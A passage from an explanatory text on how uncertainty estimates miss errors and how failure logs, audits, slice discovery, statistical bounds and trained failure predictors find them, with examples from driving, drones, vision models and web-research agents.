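Taylor and colleagues found a similar problem at a less extreme threshold. They trained a second model to estimate the probability that each detection was a real object. If overlooking an object is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep any detection with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. On ordinary driving images, calibration error averaged only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog, 17% of the detections near that cut-off were real, so the system would discard detections that were almost twice as likely to be real as it estimated.

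Learning when to abstain can also take more training data as the penalty for errors rises. Jiang analysed this for yes-or-no tasks with noise-free labels. When the task is to find a single cut-off on a line, abstaining removes almost all of the increase. When the task is to find an interval, abstaining reduces the data needed by only a constant factor. Penalising errors 1,000 times as heavily as abstentions then multiplies the data needed for the same average loss by on the order of 1,000.

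### Certainty about a step

An uncertainty estimate can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A car may correctly predict that another driver will turn left but be badly wrong about the path and speed of the turn. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied an ensemble of five networks that first choose a manoeuvre (straight on, left, right or stop) and then predict a path. Uncertainty about the manoeuvre detected wrong manoeuvres well on recordings from the Chinese intersection used for training, with an AUROC of 0.918, but the AUROC fell to 0.79 at an American intersection.

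Shao and colleagues tested how well uncertainty identifies badly predicted paths. They removed the most uncertain cases first and measured how far the average path error fell, on a scale where random removal scores 0% and removing the worst paths first scores 100%. Uncertainty about the manoeuvre scored 46% to 48%, and uncertainty computed from the predicted paths scored 73% to 81%. With a different prediction system, path uncertainty scored only 23% to 39%. They concluded that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures in motion prediction but needs to be used with caution.

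Robots have the same problem, since an arm can move precisely towards the wrong object. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a robot controller to output separate estimates of its progress on the task and the reliability of its next movement. They note that the reliability estimate doesn't certify safety in unfamiliar situations.

The gap between step and outcome is wider for language-model agents, which may take dozens of steps before they answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on research questions that required searching the web and reading pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could make up to 80 tool calls and tried every question eight times. The researchers computed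 five uncertainty measures at each step and tested how well these measures separated runs that would fail from those that would succeed.

| Measure | AUROC halfway | AUROC at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the text was overall) | 0.60 or less | 0.67 |
| Average token entropy | 0.60 or less | 0.66 |
| Improbability of the least likely token | 0.60 or less | 0.66 |
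| Highest token entropy | 0.60 or less | 0.67 |

The figures are averages over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the halfway figures cover only runs of at least 11 steps. Combining all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one successful run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% once it had combined the clues. The low figures were reasonable judgements of searches that it later abandoned. In a test with one model, confidence just before the last change of direction had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57, while confidence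 five steps later had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82. This pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

The wording of the request probably contributed. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely its final answer was to be correct. Two prompts about the final answer, tested with one model on two benchmarks, produced the same late rise. But in those prompts the agent was asked whether continuing on its current path would lead to the right answer, so even a perfect reply would not predict the outcome for an agent about to change paths.

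Confidence stated at the end of a run was much better, but a review rule based on it would still miss many failures. Flagging every run that finished below 80% confidence caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged runs had failed. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of the failures. For web research, a warning at the end can be early enough, because the agent has only read pages and can start again. Restarting after low final confidence gave better results than interrupting runs midway, with a similar number of steps.

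An agent that changes files or sends messages may have already done damage by then. But confidence at the halfway point was more informative in command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. The agents also changed direction less often in these tasks, perhaps because earlier commands had already altered the system.

An agent's behaviour can also give an earlier warning than its confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's judgement had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's judgement.

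## Finding gaps by reviewing recorded failures

Many of the errors described so far fall into groups that share a feature, such as fog, a missing chest tube or a tempting wrong option. An uncertainty estimate can miss every error in a group, but a person who compares the errors may notice what they share. Engineers can search for such patterns with a four-step audit.

1. Match each recorded failure to the uncertainty estimate that the system logged when it made the mistake. An estimate computed later may come from a retrained model and give a different number.
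2. Keep only the misses.
3. Group the misses by shared features, such as the weather, the predicted class or the topic of a question.
4. Collect fresh cases with those features and find the correct answers. Then compare the error rate among the cases that the system accepts with the rate for its other accepted cases.

An audit needs a log of successes as well as failures, so that we know how common each condition is. Suppose 18 of a self-driving system's 60 misses happened on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 30% of accepted cases, 18 is the number we should expect. But if they make up only 3%, we should expect about two, and the system probably has a gap there.

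The system's stated confidence is another baseline. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that some confident errors are normal, so auditors should look for more errors than the confidence predicts.

The fresh cases are necessary because errors can also cluster by chance. Suppose the error rate is 2% everywhere, and auditors sort the accepted cases into 200 groups of 50. Three or four groups will probably contain at least four errors each, an apparent error rate of 8% or more. On fresh cases, the rate in these groups would be about 2%. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that careless grouping can also produce a high error rate, and instead tests whether errors become more likely as cases fit the group's description more closely.

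### Choosing which cases to check

The records may contain few misses, so auditors often have to find more among outputs that nobody has checked. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding them with a limited number of checks. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may learn to rely on colour alone, and then confidently label every white dog a cat.

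The method has two stages and needs only the classifier's outputs and confidence scores. It starts with the cases that the classifier confidently assigned to one critical class, where false positives have serious consequences.

The first stage divides these cases into groups. An algorithm lists common patterns in the data, such as containing one word but not another. It scores each pattern on how similar its cases are in features and confidence, how much they differ from cases that fit other patterns, and how short the pattern is. It then repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most remaining cases relative to its score, until every case is in a group. Each group comes with a readable description.

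The second stage decides where to spend the checks. The algorithm first draws one random case from every group, and a person labels it. After that, it always draws from the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u(i)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar u(i)$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the number of checks in that group, and $N$ is the total number of checks. The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a small labelling cost. The first term is larger for groups that have already yielded errors, and the second is larger for groups that people have hardly checked.

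Suppose people have made 20 checks, including ten of group A that found four errors and two of group B that found none. If we ignore labelling costs, A scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17 and B scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the next check goes to B. If three more checks of B find no errors, its score falls below A's and the next check goes to A.

Checking a case also removes it from its group, which changes the share of errors among the remaining cases. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight as the group shrinks. If a group had 40 unchecked cases when a result was recorded and has 20 now, that result now counts half as much.

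Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. People could check 20% of the confident cases. The grouping concentrated the errors, with the entropy of their distribution across groups 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. With these groups, the search rule collected more reward than the alternatives on three of the four datasets, but on Amazon reviews a similar rule with a hand-chosen discount did slightly better. The full method also beat random checks, checks of the least confident cases first, and two rules that picked the cases furthest from the training data.

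In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the gaps themselves by removing whole groups from the training data, which favors a method that searches for groups. They also counted any prediction above 65% confidence as confident. A calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes at 65% confidence, so some of the errors they found may have been expected at that confidence.

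As Lakkaraju and colleagues state, the method assumes that confident errors cluster instead of occurring at random and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. If either assumption fails, the search does no better than random checks.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object to the reward. It is the same for a new kind of error as for a near-copy of one that people have already found, so the search tends to stay in the first productive group. When they applied the best possible policy under this reward to photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors showed tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding coverage instead:

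$$U=\sum_x c(x)\,\max_{q\in S}\text{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of errors found so far, $c(x)$ is the classifier's confidence on case $x$, and similarity is measured between $x$ and the closest error in $S$. An error much like one already found, such as a second tabby near a cage, adds almost nothing to this sum, but the first error in another part of the data can add a lot. In the paper's experiments, a search with this reward covered the data better than the earlier approach. Coverage seems the better goal for an audit, because engineers need to know about each gap more than they need twenty examples of one.

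### Paying people to find confident errors

Even a good search rule can only choose among cases already collected, and some errors are so rare that the collection may contain none. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Less than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of each class, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

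They therefore paid people on a crowdwork site to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each error, with more for errors made at higher confidence. Trusted reviewers decided the correct answer.

The first versions of the scheme worked badly. Workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer at once. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers solved this by making each type of error a separate task.

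Workers found errors at a higher rate than the usual quality check, in which reviewers read random pages spread evenly over the classifier's range of scores. For hate speech, the classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted, against 9% of the pages in the usual check. For adult content, it mislabeled more than 25% and 16%, respectively. A quarter of the errors that workers found were on pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors from the usual check were near the decision boundary.

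The errors the workers found also seemed to follow patterns, because a new model trained on some of them could classify the others well. That model did poorly on errors from the usual check, so the two methods had found different kinds of error. The 27% is a share of submissions, so an advertiser can't use it to estimate how often hateful pages get through.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines an algorithm with paid workers who search for the classifier's errors. The algorithm approximates the classifier's confident predictions with simple rules, and workers are shown a rule and challenged to come up with an example that contradicts it. The rule gives them a starting point, which they had to think of themselves in the original scheme.

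### Grouping errors and describing the groups

Grouping cases is easy if each one comes with labels for weather, location or topic, but photographs and free text often have none. Researchers call a group of cases that share an attribute a "slice", and they call the search for slices with many errors "slice discovery". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does slice discovery in three steps.

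1. A network trained on images and their captions turns each image into a list of numbers. It does the same for text, so a photograph of a snowy road ends up close to the words "snowy road".
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar numbers, correct labels and predictions. A group might contain only photographs of empty skies in which a classifier saw birds.
3. The method averages the numbers for each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose numbers match the result best.

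The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on their type.

The results depended on which numbers the first step used. With real trained classifiers on photographs, the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the true slice was almost 15 percentage points lower using the classifier's own internal features than using features from separately trained networks. Feature collapse would predict this gap. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from a misleading correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a chest tube has to represent the tube.

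About two thirds of the weak slices went undetected, even though the researchers knew that each setting contained at least one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give people a false sense of security, and advise continuing ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data. The results also depend on how people describe groups. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that different people label the same images very differently. *CB-SLICE* (2026) finds slices using concepts that people have annotated, so the annotations must include the concepts behind the failures.

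For language models, a search can generate new test cases as well as group the failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions in an existing benchmark and builds a tree of new ones. At each step, it either looks for a topic far from those already covered or slightly changes an earlier question. To choose which question to build on, it uses the failure rate on questions derived from each candidate, plus a bonus for rarely explored candidates, much like the 2016 method's rule for choosing groups. GPT-5.2 writes the new question and uses web search and Python code to establish the right answer. The tested model then tries to answer the question.

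The system groups failures by both the question and the type of mistake. A language model then describes each group by comparing typical failures with one another. It also compares failures at the group's edge with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, which helps identify where the weakness ends.

Huang and colleagues applied ProbeLLM to 12 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. For four of them, existing benchmarks gave 2 to 6 groups of failures per model, while ProbeLLM gave 10 to 19. A larger number of failures doesn't explain the difference. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the 4 benchmark groups held 121 failures and ProbeLLM's 10 groups held 108. However, in the five models for which the paper reports it, about 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no group.

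The tested models failed on 31% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The search is designed to move towards questions that cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. ProbeLLM also looks for errors of any kind, regardless of the model's confidence. To find the failures that uncertainty estimates miss, auditors would have to log an estimate for every answer and keep only the confident failures.

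### Failures that nobody recorded

A failure log contains only the failures that someone noticed, and people are less likely to notice misses because nobody reviews them. In the 10,000-case example, reviewers saw 400 of the 500 errors. Suppose they record all 400, but users report only 10 of the 100 misses. The log then contains 410 errors, of which 2.4% are misses, although the true share is 20%. Anyone who relied on the log would conclude that review catches almost 98% of errors, when it catches 80%.

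Failure records can miss errors that nobody notices. A bank learns about most credit card fraud because customers complain, but an advertising firm may never learn that its classifier approved a hateful page. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on the developers' public issue pages. Crashes made up 61.1% and incorrect behaviour 33.9%. We can't use these figures to estimate how often the models are wrong, because a crash stops a user's work, while a fluent wrong answer may go unnoticed. The researchers also searched for reports with words such as "error" and "crash", which probably raised the share of crashes.

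*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, complaint or manual review, typically weeks or months later. The sample is small and necessarily leaves out failures that nobody has discovered.

Sometimes the record is wrong. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes community clinics without CT scanners, where doctors record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on those records will repeat the misdiagnosis, and its answer will match the record. Even an audit of every record would miss the error, because finding it requires a CT scan.

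### Interventions without a failure

Self-driving car records also include events that were not failures. A disengagement occurs when the system hands over control or the driver takes it, and drivers sometimes take over when the car would have handled the situation. A failure predictor trained on unfiltered disengagements would partly learn to predict when drivers are cautious.

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates such cases by checking whether nearby road users behaved in ways that were unusual in the driving system's training history. A model trained on that history generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the method counts the behaviour as out-of-distribution. It searches the recording for the first such moment before the driver took over. If it finds none, it classifies the intervention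 as casual, meaning the driving system needs no correction.

The method correctly found no policy failure in 2,221 of 2,400 casual cases (92.5%) and in 568 of 600 cases (94.7%) with another cause, such as rubbish on the road that the perception system had overlooked. Accuracy on the casual cases rose to 99.7% when the researchers counted only road users within 20 metres. But the casual cases were ordinary driving frames that the researchers assumed to be casual, and the other 600 came from a simulator, so neither test used real interventions by overcautious drivers.

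The method has a more serious limitation for an audit of misses. If the system confidently makes a bad decision while everyone else on the road behaves normally, the method will label the driver's intervention casual and discard it. Auditors could use the method to sort disengagements but should also examine a random sample of those it discards.

In the first step of an audit, the uncertainty estimate logged at the takeover may be the wrong one to examine, because the mistake often begins before the driver reacts. The estimate could already be high by the takeover, even though it was low when the system made its mistake. Zhou and colleagues retrained the driving system in simulations built from the recordings. When the simulations began at the takeover, performance barely improved. When they began at the earlier moment the method had identified, the system passed 82% of tests with pedestrians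 and cyclists, compared with 55% after training on plain replays.

### What random checks can establish

To find out how often misses occur, auditors need to check a random sample of accepted cases, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Neither a log of reports nor a targeted search can give this rate.

Suppose auditors check 300 random accepted cases and find no errors. If a share $p$ of all accepted cases is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

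$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

The bound is about $3/n$ for $n$ cases, so statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 1%, auditors would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors in 300 cases. In the 10,000-case example, 100 of the 9,000 accepted cases were wrong, and a sample of 300 would have contained none of them about 3% of the time.

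The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that the cases are independent, that reviewers recognize every error, and that the system and its inputs stay the same afterwards. If the 300 cases are frames from ten car journeys, they contain much less information than frames from 300 separate journeys. If reviewers recognize only 80% of errors, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a complete failure on a rare class. Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier labels every page harmless. Its error rate is 0.1%, and a random sample of 300 pages would contain no errors about 74% of the time. Random checks work best alongside targeted searches, which find examples of rare errors but can't measure how common they are. Auditors can also check more cases from an important group, as long as they choose at random within each group and weight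 the results by group size.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

A clean sample limits how often the system fails, but engineers who have collected many failures may also want to know whether they have seen every kind. The Good-Turing estimate uses the types that appear only once:

$$P(\text{next failure is of a new type})\approx\frac{\text{number of types seen once}}{\text{number of recorded failures}}$$

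If 200 recorded failures include 30 types that each occurred once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

This works because a failure picked at random from the 200 has a 30/200 chance of being the only one of its type. If the failures are independent draws from the same source, the most recent one is no different from a randomly picked one, so the chance that its type was new when it arrived is about 15%. The chance for the next failure is almost the same.

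The estimate assumes that the mix of failures is stable and that people sort them consistently. Two reviewers will get different estimates from the same log if one records "cyclist in rain" and "cyclist at night" as separate types and the other records both as "cyclist". The 15% also doesn't show how many types remain or how serious they are.

Neither calculation is reliable if the log records only some errors. Suppose auditors check the log entries for 300 randomly chosen accepted cases and find no reported errors. If people notice and report only 10% of errors, the rule of three bounds the rate of reported errors at 1%, which is compatible with a true error rate of 10%.

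The Good-Turing estimate likewise covers only the next recorded failure. Suppose half of all failures are of types that nobody ever notices. The other half produces the log of 200, with its estimate of 15%. For the next failure of any kind, the chance of a type missing from the log is

$$0.5\times 15\%+0.5\times 100\%=57.5\%$$

Collecting failures through random checks would avoid this bias, except for errors that reviewers can't recognize, but it is slow. At the 1.1% error rate in the 10,000-case example, auditors would need to check about 18,000 accepted cases to find 200 misses.

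## Training a failure predictor on recorded failures

Engineers who have collected enough failures can use them to train a second model, a failure predictor, which estimates how likely the main model is to fail in a given case. The procedure is much the same for cars, robots and image models.

1. Label past runs as successes or failures. A run might be a pair of photographs, ten seconds of driving or one attempt to pick up a cup.
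2. Choose what the predictor sees, such as camera images, speed and steering data, or the main model's outputs or internal activations.
3. Train the predictor to tell failures from successes. The runs should be new to the main model, which makes unusually few errors on its own training data.
4. Set an alarm threshold on further runs, for example by fixing an acceptable rate of false alarms.
5. Test the predictor on conditions absent from its training, such as other roads or other tasks.

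### How it can learn an error that an ensemble shares

Suppose all five networks in a car's ensemble misjudge the edge of the road on wet nights, but agree as closely as they do on dry days. The level of disagreement between them then gives no warning. The log holds 10,000 clips. Of the 400 clips from wet nights, 60 ended in a failure (15%), compared with 96 of the other 9,600 (1%).

A predictor $g$ learns from these clips by minimizing

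$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[z_i\ln g(x_i)+(1-z_i)\ln(1-g(x_i))\bigr]$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if clip $i$ ended in a failure and 0 otherwise. If wet nights are the only pattern the predictor can pick out, this loss is lowest when $g$ is 15% for wet nights and 1% for everything else. We calculate an ensemble's disagreement without the true answer, whereas each label $z_i$ depends on what really happened. That is why the predictor can learn an error that all five networks share.

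A failure predictor can catch an error that uncertainty estimates miss only if its inputs reveal the conditions in which the error occurs. If it reads features from a network that has discarded the difference between wet and dry roads, it can do no better than assign every clip the average risk of 1.56%. The log must also contain the error. If nobody has recorded a failure in snow, nothing in particular in the training data will lead the predictor to raise the risk there.

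### Introspection from the outside

Engineers often call this approach introspection, although a separate predictor learns where the system tends to fail from recorded failures, rather than relying on the system's own uncertainty estimates.

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a failure predictor for a small drone that flew through a forest with a single forward-facing camera. A vision system estimated how far away the trees were, and a planner chose among 78 short flight paths. To get labels, the researchers also recorded the scene with a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably, and calculated the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly classed as clear or blocked. The predictor learned to estimate the system's reliability from the images and the motion between them.

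Daftry and colleagues compared the predictor with the vision system's own uncertainty, the average variance of its depth estimates. They discarded the images that each score rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. The error was lower when they used the predictor. With a cruder method of estimating depth, the system's own uncertainty ranked images barely better than chance, but the predictor still worked. They suggest combining the two scores where there is enough computing power.

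The researchers also tested the predictor in flight. When it predicted a high risk of failure, the drone stopped following its plan and moved for three seconds without rotating, to get better images. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. The alarms came during overexposed images, fast turns and, in one case, open ground unlike anything in the training data. Some of the benefit must come from the emergency movements, which the researchers had designed by hand for failures they already knew about.

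Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) applied the idea to cars in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They split about 150,000 recorded driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part and a failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. They defined a failure as the model's steering angle or speed differing from the human driver's by more than a set amount at some point in the next two seconds.

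The test assumed that a person could drive for only part of the journey, so the system had to choose when to hand over control. Using the predictor to choose prevented more failures than handing over at regular intervals or whenever the variance from Monte Carlo dropout was highest. When the person did a quarter of the driving, the gain over regular intervals was 19% if a failure meant a difference of 5 degrees in steering or 2 km/h in speed, and 154% if it meant 10 degrees or 5 km/h. Hecker and colleagues suspect that the gain was smaller under the stricter thresholds because noise in the recorded steering and speed made the labels less accurate.

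These failures were disagreements with a human driver, and many were harmless. The driving model wasn't given a route, so at an intersection it couldn't predict which way the driver would turn. This may partly explain why dropout did worse. Its variance is meant to measure what the network hasn't learned, and more training wouldn't reveal the driver's destination. The failure predictor only had to learn that the model often fails at intersections.

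### Seven seconds before a disengagement

Recorded disengagements come closer to real failures. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, on data that BMW research vehicles had gathered over three months. Its inputs were the vehicle's state data and the number of objects the car had detected, from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

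In a second paper, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, added a model that reads camera images. The camera model learns to recognize difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance. The state model reacts to fast changes just before a failure, such as sudden braking or swerving. Each model produces a probability of failure, and the system averages them:

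$$p=\frac{p_{\text{camera}}+p_{\text{state}}}{2}$$

If a car approaches a crowded intersection smoothly, the camera model might predict a risk of 0.8 and the state model 0.2, for an average of 0.5. A sudden swerve on an empty road might produce the same average with the two numbers reversed. Averaging lets either model raise the estimated risk, but it also weakens a warning from only one of them.

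On 14 hours of automated driving, the combined system predicted failures seven seconds ahead with an accuracy of more than 85%, at a false-positive rate of 20%. It beat earlier failure predictors by more than 15%. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), where the team worked, describes the data as about 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene. In TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), the team's leader, Eckehard Steinbach, says "we completely ignore what the car thinks". The method therefore works with any self-driving system, but it is "introspection" only in a loose sense.

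"Accuracy" could mean two things here. It could be the detection rate, so that the system raises an alarm before 85% of failures. People often quote a detection rate together with a false-positive rate, so this reading is natural. In the word's usual sense, accuracy is the share of all driving windows that the system classifies correctly. A false-positive rate of 20% means that the system is right about 80% of the safe windows. To reach 85% overall, at least a quarter of the test windows would have to precede a failure, even if the system caught every one:

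$$0.25\times 100\%+0.75\times 80\%=85\%$$

With equal numbers of both kinds of window, the detection rate would be 90%. The dataset may be balanced this way, judging by its size. If each of the 2,500 interventions came with ten seconds of driving, they would total about 7 hours, and an equal amount of uneventful driving would bring the total to 14 hours. This is only a guess, but the system catches most failures in the test data under either assumption.

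### The cost of a 20% false-positive rate

On the road, few windows precede a failure. Suppose 10 windows in 1,000 do, and the system detects 85% of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure follows | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| No failure follows | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| All windows | 206.5 | 793.5 | 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 24 is real. Raising the detection rate to 90% would hardly change this, because it would add only half a true alarm on average and leave the 198 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.9%.

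If the windows are ten seconds long and consecutive, 1,000 of them cover 2.8 hours, and a false alarm sounds every 50 seconds on average. A driver would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. The same predictor could still be useful if the car responded by slowing down a little, because the probability of failure is 4.1% when an alarm sounds, compared with 1% overall. By the cost rule for reviews, slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents the failure and the failure would be more than about 24 times as bad as slowing down.

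The labels are also uncertain, since they may include interventions by overcautious drivers. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hofbauer describes a follow-up that used more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of BMW test drives. Its predictor uses the car's planned paths, which contain information about the next few seconds that a record of past speed and steering lacks. In an analysis of detection and false-alarm rates, it improved on earlier predictors that use similarly compact data by more than 3%.

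### Ensembles in a driving simulator

Uncertainty estimates can also predict driving failures without any recorded failures to learn from. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested this in a simulator where a network trained only on sunny-weather data steers a car from camera images. In the test recordings, the car left the track 265 times, sometimes in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and sometimes in sunshine with networks that the testers had deliberately made faulty.

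The researchers computed the variance among an ensemble's steering predictions for every image and took the highest value in each second. They set the alarm threshold so that about 0.1% of the values from normal sunny driving would exceed it. They checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table shows the results averaged over these times and all the test recordings. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of failures caught, and F3 combines the two, giving much more weight to recall.

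| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (best version) | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% |

Neither rival monitor was trained on failures. SelfOracle is a network that learns to compress and rebuild images of normal driving, and it raises an alarm when it rebuilds a new image badly. ThirdEye maps the image regions that most influence the driving network and checks whether the map is unusual compared with normal driving. The study therefore shows that ensembles can beat other ways of detecting unusual conditions, but not whether they would beat a predictor trained on failures, like the one from Munich.

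The weather tests also suit ensembles, because snow is unfamiliar to a network trained in sunshine and the members are likely to react to it differently. The ensemble of five also caught 92% of the faulty networks' failures, which seem harder to detect because they happened in familiar weather. An ensemble that steers the car has to detect its own errors, but this one consisted of other, well-trained networks that scored recordings of the faulty networks' drives, so there was no reason to expect it to share their faults.

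The ensemble of 50 caught every failure one second ahead. Three seconds ahead, it caught 84%, and only 70% in the milder weather tests. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour in this simulator, but a driver who has stopped watching the road may need longer.

### A probe inside a 3D vision model

Unlike most of the predictors for cars and drones, a probe reads the main model's internal activations, which may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the outputs. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Thirumani Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested this on VGGT, a model that estimates a scene's 3D shape and the camera positions from photographs. VGGT gives a confidence for each point in the scene but none for the camera positions.

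The test used 903 difficult pairs of photographs in 97 categories, such as an aerial view paired with a view from the ground. People had marked about 11 matching points in each pair. Once we know how two cameras were positioned relative to each other, a point in one photograph can match only points along a certain line in the other. The researchers counted a pair as a failure if the marked points typically lay more than 50 pixels from the lines calculated from VGGT's camera positions. VGGT failed on 34.9% of pairs.

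The probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs were 128 numbers that summarize one late layer. The researchers always tested it on categories absent from its training data. They repeated the experiment with a second model, π³.

| Score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT's own confidence | 0.797 | 0.699 |
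| Classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs | 0.777 | – |
| Probe on VGGT | 0.935 | 0.900 |
| π³'s own confidence | 0.622 | 0.528 |
| Classifier trained on all of π³'s outputs | 0.769 | – |
| Probe on π³ | 0.917 | 0.927 |

The most confident half of the pairs is the harder and more relevant test, because a rule based on confidence would accept them. VGGT failed on 12.2% of these pairs. The classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs learned from the same failure labels as the probe but did no better than VGGT's raw confidence, so the probe's advantage must come from the activations.

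With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 87.6% of the failures, and 78.9% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 276 failures caught, 39 missed and 74 false alarms. A threshold on VGGT's confidence that flagged about as many pairs missed about 100 failures. Failures made up 3.8% of the half of the pairs that the probe rated least likely to fail, compared with 12.4% of the half with the highest VGGT confidence.

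These figures depend on how common failures are, as they do for cars. The 74 false alarms come from 588 successes, a rate of 12.6%. If only 10 pairs in 1,000 were failures and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the probe would catch about 9 of them and raise about 125 false alarms.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Shuffling the failure labels lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.516, close to chance. Image size and shape alone gave an AUROC of 0.498. Changing the definition of failure from 50 pixels to 10, 20 or 100 left the probe's AUROC between 0.911 and 0.929, still far above that of VGGT's confidence. The probe also did more than recognize difficult photographs. Its AUROC never rose above about 0.65 in the layers that process each photograph separately, but it jumped to 0.93 within a few of the middle layers that combine the two views.

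The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to VGGT learning its confidence separately for each pixel, so the confidence describes how certain each point is, not whether the two cameras fit together. The combined features still contain evidence that the cameras don't fit, but the part of the network that outputs their positions discards it. Engineers had to supply labelled failures to find this evidence, so the paper's claim that VGGT "knows" when it is wrong means only that a probe can detect the failure from the features.

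### Where the probe fails

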